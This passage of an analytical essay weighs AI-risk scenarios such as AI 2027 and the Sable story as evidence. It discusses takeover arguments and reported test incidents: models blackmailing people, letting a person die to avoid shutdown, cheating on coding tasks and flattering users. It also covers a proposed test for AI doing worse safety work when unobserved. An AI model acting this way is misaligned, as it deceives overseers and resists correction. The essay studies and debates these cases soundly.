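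Marcus has a better argument, which is that AI has a history of missed deadlines. In 2012 people expected driverless cars everywhere by 2017. That history provides a base rate, and it was a good reason to doubt dates as early as 2027. Marcus concluded that the story almost certainly underestimated the time left by years, if not decades. METR's estimate is strong evidence against an error of decades, and if AGI arrived around 2030, the November forecast would be off by much less than that.

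### Losing to a stronger player

Critics sometimes ask exactly how an AI would defeat humanity, and treat a weak answer as a reason not to worry. Yudkowsky and others reply that a beginner playing the world chess champion should expect to lose, even without knowing which moves will lose the game.

In chess, it is possible to predict who will probably win without predicting the moves. Under the usual rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91%, and one rated 800 points above should score about 99%. These predictions are based on the two players' results in earlier games. So being unable to describe how something would happen is not a good reason to conclude that it won't.

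However, the chess prediction relies on facts that people dispute in the case of AI. We know that the champion is playing against us and wants to win, whereas Barnett and colleagues doubt that AI systems will want anything that requires killing people. We also know how much stronger the champion is. And in chess the two sides start equal, so skill decides almost everything, but a champion who starts without most of the pieces can lose to a beginner. An AI might begin without factories, armies or legal rights. If it is persuasive and good at planning, it might acquire them, as happens in *AI 2027*, but that claim needs its own argument.

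If, as the chess argument holds, we can be confident of the ending without knowing the route, then an account of Sable's moves helps people picture the ending but adds no support for it. Likewise, showing that one of Sable's moves wouldn't work doesn't refute Yudkowsky and Soares unless it also shows something about AI systems in general.

### Stories in which things go well

Stories of cheerful or uneventful futures should face the same tests. In the ending of *AI 2027* where the company slows down, a few months are enough to make the AI safe. The researcher at MIRI called this a set of "wildly optimistic miracles", and Lifland agrees that the people in that ending couldn't have been confident of success. The interviewer suggested that *AI 2040* would be "wishcasting" about what governments do, and Lifland accepted the word. *AI 2040* is a plan told as a story, so its fluency isn't evidence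 that governments will follow it.

Barnett and colleagues describe a future that seems more ordinary. In their account, engineers made cars, planes and electricity safer by releasing versions, watching what went wrong and fixing it, and developers have made language models much more obedient in the same way since GPT-1. They expect AI to become powerful gradually, so people will have time to correct it. This story is also coherent, but it depends on four conditions. Serious problems must appear in weaker systems first, somebody must recognise them, the fix must also work on stronger systems, and developers must wait for it. If each condition has an 80% chance of being met, the chance that all four are met is about 41%.

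Those four conditions are probably related, however, as Trump's six stages were, and things could go well in other ways. For instance, AI systems might turn out to have harmless goals without any correction. The record of making past technologies safer is also evidence. But engineers learned a lot from crashes that killed some people and left everyone else able to try again. If one AI failure could be unrecoverable, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, that record is less relevant. The two sides disagree about whether there would be a long enough period of serious but survivable failures, and neither the Sable story nor the history of car safety can settle that.

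An uneventful future may also get too little attention, because few people would read a novel about it. People who check their estimates by adding up the probabilities of all the outcomes should therefore include this one.

### Stories that change what they predict

A story can influence people without being evidence. In experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed 10,800 people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, as a cause of immediate harms such as bias, or as beneficial. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about that risk, but no less concerned about immediate harms. People were much more concerned about immediate harms whichever headlines they saw. The experiments used headlines rather than full stories, and being concerned about a catastrophe isn't the same as thinking it probable.

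Readers can also mistake the date in a story for a confident prediction. According to the AI Futures Project, articles in the *Guardian* and elsewhere implied that the *AI 2027* authors had been confident about that year. Some articles then compared the authors' old most likely year with their new median, which made the delay look larger than it was. In November 2025 the authors added a note about this to the scenario's opening page. Lifland says the title probably contributed to the focus on the date.

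Stories about AI catastrophe can change how likely it is. A wiki entry on *AI 2027* quotes Alexander's hope that researchers deciding whether to let an AI think in neuralese would remember the story in which this "doomed humanity". Marcus fears that such stories make catastrophe more likely, because those about imminent superintelligence help AI companies raise money and those about a race with China encourage both governments to race.

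Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and a frightening story leads to laws that lower it to 8%. A reader gripped by the story might estimate 20%, even though the risk has fallen. If no catastrophe follows, it will be hard to tell whether the forecast was wrong or the warning worked. A story could also lead people to act in ways that raise the risk, so its popularity can be a reason to revise an estimate up or down, because of what people will do in response.

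Stories about AI can affect AI systems directly, because developers train models on text from the internet. In 2026, Cameron Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text with varying amounts of discussion about how AI behaves. Adding documents about misbehaving AI made the models choose harmful actions more often in tests, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate from 45% to 9%. Later assistant training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. The models were small and the added documents were specially written, so the result can't show how much *AI 2027* affects a commercial system. But it does mean that a sufficiently common story could make the events it describes a little more likely.

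### Incidents, tests and forecasting records

Barnett and two coauthors argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's book uses stories in place of evidence. They note that the chapter with the book's main argument spends about 800 words on a dialogue between aliens and over 1,400 on an imaginary AI company, but cites almost no experiments. Barnett and his coauthors run Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, and they acknowledge at the start that critics say their work will destroy the world.

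The book's online appendix does list incidents. Anthropic's models blackmailed people in tests, and several companies' models let a person die in a hypothetical scenario to avoid being shut down. A model cheated on coding tasks. The chatbot Grok praised Hitler, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users, and some chatbots fed users' delusions. Yudkowsky and Soares think these incidents are to be expected if AI systems have alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, so the incidents fit human-like drives better.

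Suppose a test would produce blackmail 60% of the time if AI systems were developing dangerous goals of their own, and 20% of the time if they were only imitating people in thrillers. Blackmail would then have a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of dangerous goals. A test without blackmail would have a ratio of 40% ÷ 80%, or 0.5, so anyone who counts blackmail as evidence for dangerous goals must count clean tests as evidence against them. Readers also need to know how many tests the researchers ran and whether anyone prompted the behaviour.

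Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness tells us little, because developers trained it to be friendly. That is reasonable if a chatbot with bad goals would be just as friendly, but Barnett and colleagues worry that, on this reasoning, no evidence could count against the theory. They compare it to suspecting that a colleague who brings in biscuits plans to poison the office. A commenter on their essay answers that some dangerous behaviour wouldn't appear until AI systems were capable enough to get away with it, and that a logical argument can be sound before there is any data. That may be true, but then the argument has to support the conclusion by itself. Another commenter notes that an AI with human-like drives could be dangerous too, so refuting the claim that AI would be alien doesn't show that it is safe.

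Measurements are more useful than either kind of story for judging the speed of progress, though they can disagree. METR ran a randomised trial of early-2025 AI tools and found that experienced programmers took longer when allowed to use them. When Anthropic later surveyed its technical staff, the median answer was that AI doubled their coding speed. The tools had improved by then, but people are also poor judges of their own speed, so the survey is weaker evidence than the trial.

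A storyteller's record also matters. Kokotajlo published an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021. The *AI 2027* team says that it got many things wrong but correctly predicted export controls on AI chips and $100 million training runs. Forecasters at FutureSearch, a company that worked on the team's timelines, found *AI 2027* far-fetched at the time, but a year later they wrote that many of its specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality. Such a record gives readers some reason to take the next scenario more seriously than a novelist's, at least about the speed of progress.

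No comparable record exists for extinction, and none can. But some steps toward the bad ending of *AI 2027* can be tested now, such as whether an AI does worse work on safety research when it believes nobody is checking. If evaluators ran that test on each new model and published every result, including the reassuring ones, the results, unlike another chapter of the story, could raise or lower the estimate.
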